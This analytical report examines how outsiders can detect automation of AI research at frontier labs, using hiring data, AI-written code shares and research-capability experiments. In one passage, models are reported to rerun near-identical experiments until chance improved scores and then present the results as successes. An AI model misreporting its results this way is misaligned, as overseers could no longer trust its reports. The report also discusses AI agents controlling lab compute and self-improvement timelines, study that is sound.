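Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded very quickly, and DeepMind was still adding people in 2026, so this doesn't look like an industry-wide freeze on hiring researchers. Meta is the exception, though the two trackers' figures for it seem to conflict. Both could be right, because Zeki counts engineers as well and covers all of 2025, including the summer bidding war, while the other count starts after most of that hiring and includes the layoffs of May 2026. If both are roughly correct, Meta's research staff stopped growing within about a year of the most expensive recruiting drive in the industry.

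A lab's ratio of arrivals to departures depends partly on how fast it is growing, so it is not a reliable measure of loyalty. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. To grow by 150%, the first must hire 160 people, a ratio of 16 to 1. The second needs only 37 hires to grow by 27%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, even though its researchers are no more likely to leave. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and slower growth could explain part of that fall. The latest figure is provisional because Zeki compiled its data in August, before the quarter ended.

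Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound. They made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. Those figures compare shares, and the number of these specialists probably rose, because DeepMind had two arrivals for each departure. At that rate, about 31 of them would join for every 19 who left.

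The figures for Anthropic don't fully agree either. People in AI found that nearly three-quarters of its researchers had joined within the past year. If the pool grew from 100 people to 250, about 185 were new, so only about 65 of the original 100 remained. The other 35 left or moved to jobs the tracker doesn't count. That implies about five arrivals for every departure, compared with Zeki's 22 for 2025. The trackers agree that Anthropic is growing very fast, but an outsider can't conclude much from changes of a few percentage points.

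Moves between labs are less useful for detecting automation than for working out which lab is ahead. Sixty percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Each of those moves changed two labs' headcounts but not their total. An outsider has to add up headcount across labs to see whether they need fewer researchers.

### Separating researchers from everyone else

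Hiring announcements usually cover the whole company. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Fortune (2026) summarised in March. Most of the new jobs would be in product development, engineering, research and sales. Without a breakdown, the extra 3,500 people could include a few hundred researchers or well over a thousand.

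Total headcount was a better guide to research hiring when labs were small and sold little. In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Anthropic's staff has since grown to thousands, including a large commercial workforce. Its research pool grew about 2.5-fold in the year to August 2026, while its total headcount grew 2.5- to 2.9-fold over roughly the same period. The research pool therefore seems to have grown as fast as the company as a whole, or slightly slower.

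Job titles with "AI" in them can mislead even more than company totals. Meta's Applied AI unit has 6,500 people, more than the roughly 4,100 research scientists that People in AI's figures imply for the whole company. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted engineers into the unit to label data, a demotion that an outside observer could mistake for growth in research staff.

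### Freezes and cuts, and the reasons companies gave

Meta paused hiring in its AI division in August 2025, weeks after making its largest offers, and described the pause as organisational planning. Several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In Futurism's *Staff Defection*, a Meta spokesperson attributed the departures to an intense recruiting process. Meta did not suggest in either explanation that AI had taken over the work.

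OpenAI did mention automation when discussing its hiring plans in January 2026. CEO Sam Altman told a livestreamed town hall that the company would "dramatically slow down" hiring but not stop. He wanted to avoid recruiting aggressively and then discovering that AI could do much of the work, according to Futurism, which linked the decision to OpenAI's heavy losses. This is the argument for waiting to hire described earlier. Yet two months later, the *Financial Times* reported the plan to nearly double OpenAI's workforce. Either OpenAI had changed its mind or it considered adding 3,500 people a slowdown. Either way, an outsider who had taken the January statement as the start of a hiring freeze would have been wrong.

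Meta went much further in 2026. At a retreat in January, its leaders drew up a plan to cut many teams by 60% and have AI do much of their daily work, according to a Reuters investigation discussed by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. They had admired start-ups in Asia that organised themselves around AI. Meta planned cuts for May and November. It laid off about 10% of its staff in May, but the night before those layoffs, with employees in open revolt, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round.

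Teams that lost 30% to 40% of their people then struggled. Product and infrastructure teams had also lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling, and some of those engineers took essential knowledge with them. Orosz (2026) argues in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that Meta wrecked a high-performing organisation within weeks. The episode mostly concerned software engineers who weren't doing AI research, but it shows that a company can cut jobs because it expects automation that hasn't arrived. Outsiders saw the layoffs immediately but didn't get a detailed account of the reasons until late August.

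Some cuts at AI companies have nothing to do with automation. 전 (2026) reports in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* that Meta hired specialists from the safety start-up Virtue AI in June 2026 and dismissed them about three months later, blaming a clash of working styles. A tracker that compared profiles once a year could miss both the hiring and the dismissals.

### GovAI's headcount metric

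Chan and colleagues, in a paper for the research organisation GovAI, propose that labs report the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team. The count would exclude people who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. Zeki's count is broader because it includes applied scientists and machine-learning engineers, many of whom work on products.

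The metric also covers how much researchers differ in performance, which a lab could estimate from salaries, code contributions, completed goals or the computing power each person gets. A widening gap could mean that AI tools are making some researchers far more productive than others. Labs already keep most of these records, so the metric would be easy to compile. Outsiders can estimate headcount, but they mostly can't estimate performance.

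A fall in researcher headcount could indicate automation, but Chan and colleagues caution that a rise wouldn't rule it out as long as any necessary task still needs people. Labs also recruit people to automate research. In summer 2026, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves future AI. Headcount by team would show whether a lab was expanding that kind of work while shrinking the rest.

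### Adverts per researcher

Headcount changes slowly because it includes people a lab hired in the past. An outsider could spot changes sooner by counting new research job adverts each quarter and dividing by the number of existing researchers, separately for junior and senior staff. Counting only new adverts excludes those that stay up for years, and dividing by existing staff adjusts for the lab's size.

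Dividing hires by headcount matters when a lab is growing quickly. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026. If total technical hiring grew 2.5-fold over that time, the number of juniors hired fell by only about a sixth. If the workforce also grew 2.5-fold, junior hires per employee fell by two-thirds.

Suppose a lab has 400 junior and 600 senior researchers, and stops looking for juniors halfway through the second quarter because AI can do their work.

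| Quarter | Junior researchers | New junior adverts | Adverts per 100 juniors | Senior researchers | New senior adverts | Adverts per 100 seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 15.0 | 600 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 420 | 40 | 9.5 | 630 | 66 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 430 | 12 | 2.8 | 660 | 72 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 415 | 8 | 1.9 | 700 | 75 | 10.7 |

Suppose the junior rate collapses while the senior rate holds steady. If the lab were short of money, adverts for senior, sales and support staff would probably fall too. After a reorganisation like the one Meta described in 2025, all research adverts might disappear and then return within a quarter or two. The case for automation would be stronger if several labs stopped advertising for juniors soon after getting better models, while still buying chips and starting new experiments.

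Chance alone could easily move a count of 60 adverts by about eight, and labs often post adverts in batches, which can add more variation. The drop to 40 in the second quarter would be suspicious, and the drop to 12 in the third would be hard to explain as noise, so an outsider could detect the freeze within about six months. Total research headcount rises in every quarter of the table, from 1,000 to 1,115. Junior headcount starts to fall only in the fourth quarter, because people who accepted offers before the freeze are still arriving. Since people also update their profiles late, an outsider relying on headcount could take most of a year to notice the freeze.

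Building the series for a real lab would take some judgement. A job title like "Researcher, Alignment" doesn't specify seniority, so someone would have to infer it from the experience the advert asks for. Labs also approach many of their most senior recruits privately, which makes the senior rate too low, though it could still reveal a trend. And because adverts cost almost nothing to post, a lab could hide a hiring freeze by advertising jobs it didn't intend to fill. Outsiders would therefore need to check the adverts against actual arrivals.

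Six months might be too slow, because the median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is about ten months in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast. The series would give more warning if labs stopped hiring juniors a year or two before AI could replace them, as the economics of training them suggests labs might. But an early freeze would reflect only what a lab's managers expected. Meta's managers, for example, expected to run teams with 60% fewer people.

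## What labs say about the share of code written by AI

A change in how a lab does its research can take months to show up in headcount and job adverts. Labs also publish their AI-written code share, the percentage of new code they attribute to AI, which seems to measure automation directly. At Google this share tripled in eighteen months, and at Anthropic it rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen. But the companies count different things, and writing code is only part of research.

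### Claims by company

Google's figures go back furthest, to October 2024. ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now AI-generated* covers the first, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the later ones. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes a safety report that Google DeepMind published in October 2026. Anthropic released its figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

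MobileSyrup (2026) and TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* report an executive's estimate and some internal targets for Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research gives no percentage for code written by AI. The closest source is gu-log's blog post *Inside OpenAI* (2026), which relays co-founder Greg Brockman's description of how the company's engineers work.

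| Company and date | Claim as reported | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | "More than 25%" | New code | ITPro |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | New code | The Decoder |
| Google, April 2026 | 75%, "reviewed by human developers" | New code | The Decoder |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Most | Production code | Decrypt |
| Microsoft, 2025 | "Between 20 and 30 per cent" | Code, not defined further | MobileSyrup |
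| Meta, end of 2025 | Target of 55% "agent-assisted" | Code changes in some groups | TechSpot |
| Meta, first half of 2026 | Target for 65% of engineers to write over 75% of their code with AI | Code committed by some teams | TechSpot |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Some engineers had "basically stopped writing code" | No percentage | gu-log |
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | "Low single digits" | Merged code | Anthropic |
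| Anthropic, May 2026 | "More than 80%" | Lines merged into production code | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's leaders, by June 2026 | "90% or more" | All code, including scripts and experiments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 90% | Claude's own code | LeMagIT, on the prospectus |

Meta's figures are goals, so they don't show how much code AI wrote. A team that exactly met the second target could have used AI to write as little as 49% of its code, assuming that all its engineers produced the same amount and the other 35% of them didn't use AI.

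In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He was wrong about the software industry. Google, which has some of the best tools available, was at about 50% after six months and 75% after a little more than a year. He was much closer about Anthropic, though by the company's stricter measure the share was still only somewhere above 80% in May 2026. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, forecast 95% by 2030. That was too slow if Anthropic is any guide, since it reported 90% more than three years before 2030.

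### What counts as written by AI

A company can count the lines that engineers accept from an autocomplete tool, even if they delete some a minute later. With coding agents, it can count the lines in merged changes, meaning changes that someone has approved and added to the shared code. It can also count whole changes, which gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new program. Google hasn't explained which of these it uses.

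Suppose a team merges 20 changes in a week, totaling 10,000 lines of code. AI wrote two of them alone, each a 3,000-line set of tests. It drafted six more totaling 2,000 lines, of which people rewrote 500. People wrote the other twelve by hand, which also total 2,000 lines.

| What the company counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines that AI drafted and engineers accepted | 80% |
| Lines by AI that remain after human edits | 75% |
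| The same, leaving out tests | 38% |
| Changes that AI drafted | 40% |
| Changes in which people wrote nothing | 10% |

AI wrote three-quarters of the team's code, but people worked on 90% of the changes. Google DeepMind similarly reported that AI wrote most of its production code and, according to Decrypt, that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a person can work on a change even when AI writes most of its code.

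The share also depends on what a company leaves out. If AI also wrote 10,000 lines of scripts that the team ran once and never merged, including them would raise the 75% to 88%. This is one reason for the gap between Anthropic's 80% and its leaders' 90%, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% also leaves out some of Claude's work and counts code generated automatically by other software as not written by Claude, so people didn't write all of the remaining 20%.

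Claude's true share of the code written at Anthropic is probably well above 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the engineer would be writing the other 20% by hand, which is 1.6 times as much code per day as they merged in 2024. Engineers who spend their days directing agents are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did then.

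Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. This measure is more useful to outsiders than a line count, but the estimates come from AI models, and the code belongs to a product, so it doesn't show how fast OpenAI's research is going.

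### Why AI can write all the code without doing all the research

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the time coding and the rest choosing ideas, planning experiments and interpreting results. A project that takes ten hours then includes four hours of coding. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, those four hours become half an hour and the project takes 6.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share c of the time and becomes s times as fast:

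total speed-up = 1/((1 − c) + c/s)

Even if coding took no time, the other six hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI could be writing 100% of the code in both cases.

Some of the other work may even grow. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 32 hours to read eight times as much. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, which would still have left the rest for people to find.

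Whether the lab needs fewer researchers depends on how much research it wants. If its 100 researchers each finish a project in 6.5 hours instead of 10, the lab could do the same research with 65 people, but would need 130 to do twice as much.

Faster coding can also change how people do research, and then the limit of 1.67 no longer holds. Instead of spending hours deciding which version of an idea to test, a researcher could test four. In the example, coding four versions would take two hours. If skipping the decision cut the other work from six hours to three, the project would take five hours, twice as fast as before. But the researcher would be running eight times as many experiments per hour worked. Unless the lab had spare chips, the researcher would have to go back to choosing carefully.

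OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It notes that the company's compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so code being easier to produce may not be the main cause.

### How much research is in eight times as much code?

Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code. Finishing projects 1.5 times as fast would explain only a 1.5-fold increase if each project needed the same amount of code. Either the engineers found a lot more code worth writing, or much of the extra code adds little.

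Thomas Kwa (2026) leans towards the first explanation in a note for METR. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so the amount of extra code they choose to produce is evidence of how useful it is. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time originally spent on coding. An eightfold increase in code therefore multiplies output by about 2.8 (8^0.5) if coding originally took half the time, or 2.3 if it took 40%. The 2.8 figure barely changes if coding and other work are fairly strong complements or substitutes.

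Kwa gives two reasons these numbers may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the data were too noisy for a precise estimate. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the gain in researchers' output would be close to twofold. Kwa's central guess is 2.5-fold, and he warns that colleagues at METR disagree.

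Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more sceptical. One of its writers guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's committed code would then have to be much lower than before, but the new code could be good and still not matter much. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour is misleading.

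Evidence from software developers in general also favours caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in released software. The number of new apps rose moderately, and total use of apps didn't rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. Kwa's argument works only if coding and other research work can substitute for each other more easily than that. The two elasticities measure slightly different things, and lab researchers may be better than most developers at turning extra code into something useful. Even so, an eightfold rise in code should probably count for less than Kwa allows.

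Anthropic's staff report larger gains than any of these estimates. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 people on its research teams said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, which has made controlled tests hard to run.

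### Similar code shares at labs that report different progress

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have AI write most of their code, but the evidence about their progress is very different. If the share of code written by AI were a good measure of research automation, labs with similar shares should be speeding up by similar amounts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. According to Decrypt, DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Yet The Decoder reports that engineers and agents at Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier.

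For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside group, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a broad index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

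METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, though its assessment is still better evidence than any lab's account of itself.

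Google DeepMind's account had changed by late November. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He had also said on the lab's podcast that AI agents control part of its compute and choose experiments to run with it, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026). He said full self-improvement was still far away.

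These remarks needn't contradict the October report. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Google had already said in October that AI was automating parts of this work. AI could also help a lab release models more often without making capability rise any faster over a year. The agents may also have improved a lot since the report. We can't tell without a new measurement from Google, and the October finding deserves more weight because it at least refers to an index.

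### Reasons to overstate and understate

Anthropic sells a coding agent, so a high share of AI-written code is good advertising. Nolan (2026) points out that the company published its June figures while preparing to go public and calling for an industry-wide pause in AI development. Impressive figures helped with both. Google's best model was months late by July, and investors were questioning the company's place in the AI race, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's remarks gave investors a reason to be more hopeful.

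Targets can inflate the numbers even if no executive means to mislead. An engineer at Meta whose team has to reach 75% has a reason to use AI for code that would be quicker to write by hand. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

In a safety report, a company has more reason to play down the effect, because evidence of rapid acceleration could lead to stricter safeguards. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, whose central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

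The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic seems to have rounded in its own favor, which is a much smaller fault than hiding the acceleration.

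Labs also choose what to publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, yet it volunteers the share of its code written by AI. Perhaps it discloses this figure because rivals can't learn much from it, in which case other outsiders can't either.

### Reading the code share alongside pay and hiring

Anthropic's research staff more than doubled in the year that AI's share of its code passed 80%, so labs don't necessarily stop hiring researchers once AI writes most of their code. The share can't rise much further, and if it went from 90% to 99%, outsiders would learn little about whether AI had begun to choose the experiments.

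The share of work that still needs a person can fall much further. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what researchers' agents produced. If a lab froze hiring and raised pay while the share of work needing a person stayed the same, a shortage of money or of good candidates would be a better explanation than automation. If that share fell by half within a year, automation would become a much more likely explanation.

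OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, more than most frontier-lab researchers earn. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents at once while most use them sparingly. If the heavy users get more done, labs should be willing to pay them far more than their colleagues. But OpenAI's figures measure only usage, and some heavy users may just be wasteful.

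OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is more informative about junior hiring than any percentage of code, because such tasks are close to the work labs give beginners. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A junior hired in early 2027 would have little more than a year before then, and in the earlier example a lab needed three years to recover the cost of training one. If OpenAI is still recruiting many beginners in 2027, its managers probably expect either to miss that date or to need people afterwards.

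## Experiments and interviews on how far AI replaces AI researchers

OpenAI's hiring in 2027 will show what its managers expect, but several outside groups have already tested how well AI does research. The ideal test of whether AI complements researchers or substitutes for them would measure how much a researcher adds to what AI can do alone, but most of these tests measure only part of this.

### Trials with experienced developers

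The best-known trial, run by METR from February to June 2025, used models that are now very out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so AI at that stage neither replaced the developers nor made them more productive. The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

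A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helped most, and the true benefit was probably larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

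METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At that rate, a lab would need 45% less of people's time for the same amount of this work, though it might choose to do more of it. The pilot covered only one task, and comparing two models doesn't show how much the people contributed to the result.

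### Testing research taste

Speeding up a script is mostly engineering, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested part of research taste, the skill labs are thought to pay the most for. It gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model or expert described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The model or expert then decided what to try next. The experiments could use up to 40 hours in total on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Because the same agent did all the coding, differences in the results mainly reflected how well each participant chose and interpreted experiments.

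The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert took 40 hours to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

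This is the clearest evidence so far that AI can replace people in choosing experiments, at least when someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. However, Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly speed. Its final results improved on a simple baseline by only 14% more than the best experts' did, and by that measure models have taken about 15 months to double their performance. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

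Real research rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the best expert's to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts always had the scoring method, and they might also have done worse without it.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found that none contained a truly new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. Most of the experts combined known methods. The problems therefore didn't show whether people are better than AI at inventing things.

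The experts were also paid much less than the researchers labs compete for. Their average of $119 an hour comes to about $240,000 for a full-time year, which is less than a quarter of typical pay at a frontier lab and less than 1% of what star researchers reportedly earn. Someone who earns $30 million may have much better research taste than the best of three people paid $119 an hour, or may earn that much for something other than taste.

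### When nobody has defined success

Epoch AI set a harder problem, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

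Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. A more generous figure, which ignores how much Sol's method slowed training, is 35%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their methods as if they had succeeded. People had to check all the results, which makes those who can spot a false result more valuable.

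Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. They still couldn't match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra money for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

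The agents started with ideas close to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with over half of their AI budget unspent. These results suggest that labs need fewer people for engineering, but still need people who know when to persist and when to start again.

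Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. AI as Normal Technology's researchers acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, though they recruited collaborators with other views. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

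These results conflict with TasteVal less than they seem to, because they mostly come from weaker models.

| Model | Efficiency in TasteVal (best expert = 1) | Result on open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | Didn't match a human method it had probably seen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | Came closest to that method, but didn't match it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | Authors rejected both papers |
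| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 15% of the human method's gain; repeated the failures on one paper |

The models that failed most clearly also did worse than the best experts in TasteVal. Nobody has yet reported how Opus 5.5 does on either open-ended test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

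Neither open-ended test gave people the same task under the same limits as the AI. Epoch AI chose as its benchmark a human method that had already succeeded, and most researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not invent anything as good. The two papers took months of human work, while the agents had six days. AI could therefore fail both tests and still be as good as an ordinary researcher. The tests are more relevant to star researchers, whom labs pay for rare successes.

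### What researchers expected

AI researchers broadly predicted this order of events. For Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers said engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including 11 who worked or had worked at frontier labs. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up coding, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually run the whole process. One professor expected people to be the bottleneck by then, and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

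The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that explosive growth would follow, though 20 of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably overrepresents people with strong views, because 182 people received invitations and many participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

One interviewee who had left a frontier lab guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million of researchers' salaries. If managers agreed, they would have a strong reason to replace staff. In TasteVal, AI's relative cost was even lower, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost, but only for fixed problems.

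Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe agreed that labs were already using their best models for research, and most expected this to increase. Their disagreement about takeoff was hard to settle with evidence, because each side could explain away findings that favoured the other. Optimists thought an AI system that struggled to use a mouse merely needed better software. Sceptics thought the tasks AI had already automated were unusually easy to define and check, so automating them didn't show that AI would go on to automate the rest.

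The prediction about coding has come true. Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by May 2026 the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs coded entirely through AI. AI also handles parts of research projects, but the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote suggest that in mid-2026 it couldn't yet run the whole research process well.

The interviewees' expectations about secrecy have proved less accurate. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought labs would keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Labs do have unreleased models, and Lorica reports that METR examined results from some of Anthropic's. But Opus 5.5 is available to the public, so outsiders could find out how good it was at choosing experiments.

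Toner and colleagues proposed tracking how quickly AI moves up a "ladder" of research work with four levels: engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting a lab's direction. When they published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. By October, AI had outperformed the best experts on part of the third level, proposing experiments. No comparable test exists for setting direction, which is much of what the most senior researchers do.

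### From test scores to what a lab will pay

TasteVal found Opus 5.5 to be 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. The result therefore doesn't show how much an expert adds to the model, which a lab would want to know. If an expert and Opus 5.5 together were 2.4 times as efficient as the best expert alone, the expert would add almost nothing, but if they were five times as efficient, the expert would more than double what the lab got from its chips.

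A researcher's judgment is also worth more when more money is at stake. Suppose AI makes the right choice 90% of the time, and a researcher who checks its choices raises this to 95%. The check saves an average of $5 on a TasteVal attempt, which uses about $100 of chip time, and $5 million on a $100 million training run. So a lab could sensibly let AI choose all its small experiments and still pay someone millions to help with a few big decisions.

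In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its example was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reports that this break-even budget was a few thousand dollars for some models, while people had so far put about $250,000 of effort into the problem. But METR tested only older models. On four TasteVal problems, Opus 5.5 got better results than people for less money at every budget Jaffe and Sherburn could compare, so the break-even budget may have risen sharply.

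Scores on realistic work can also mislead. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. An employer can't cut 65% of its staff on that basis if a person still has to finish every task. But an employee who does only the last third of each task could handle more of them, so the employer might need fewer people.

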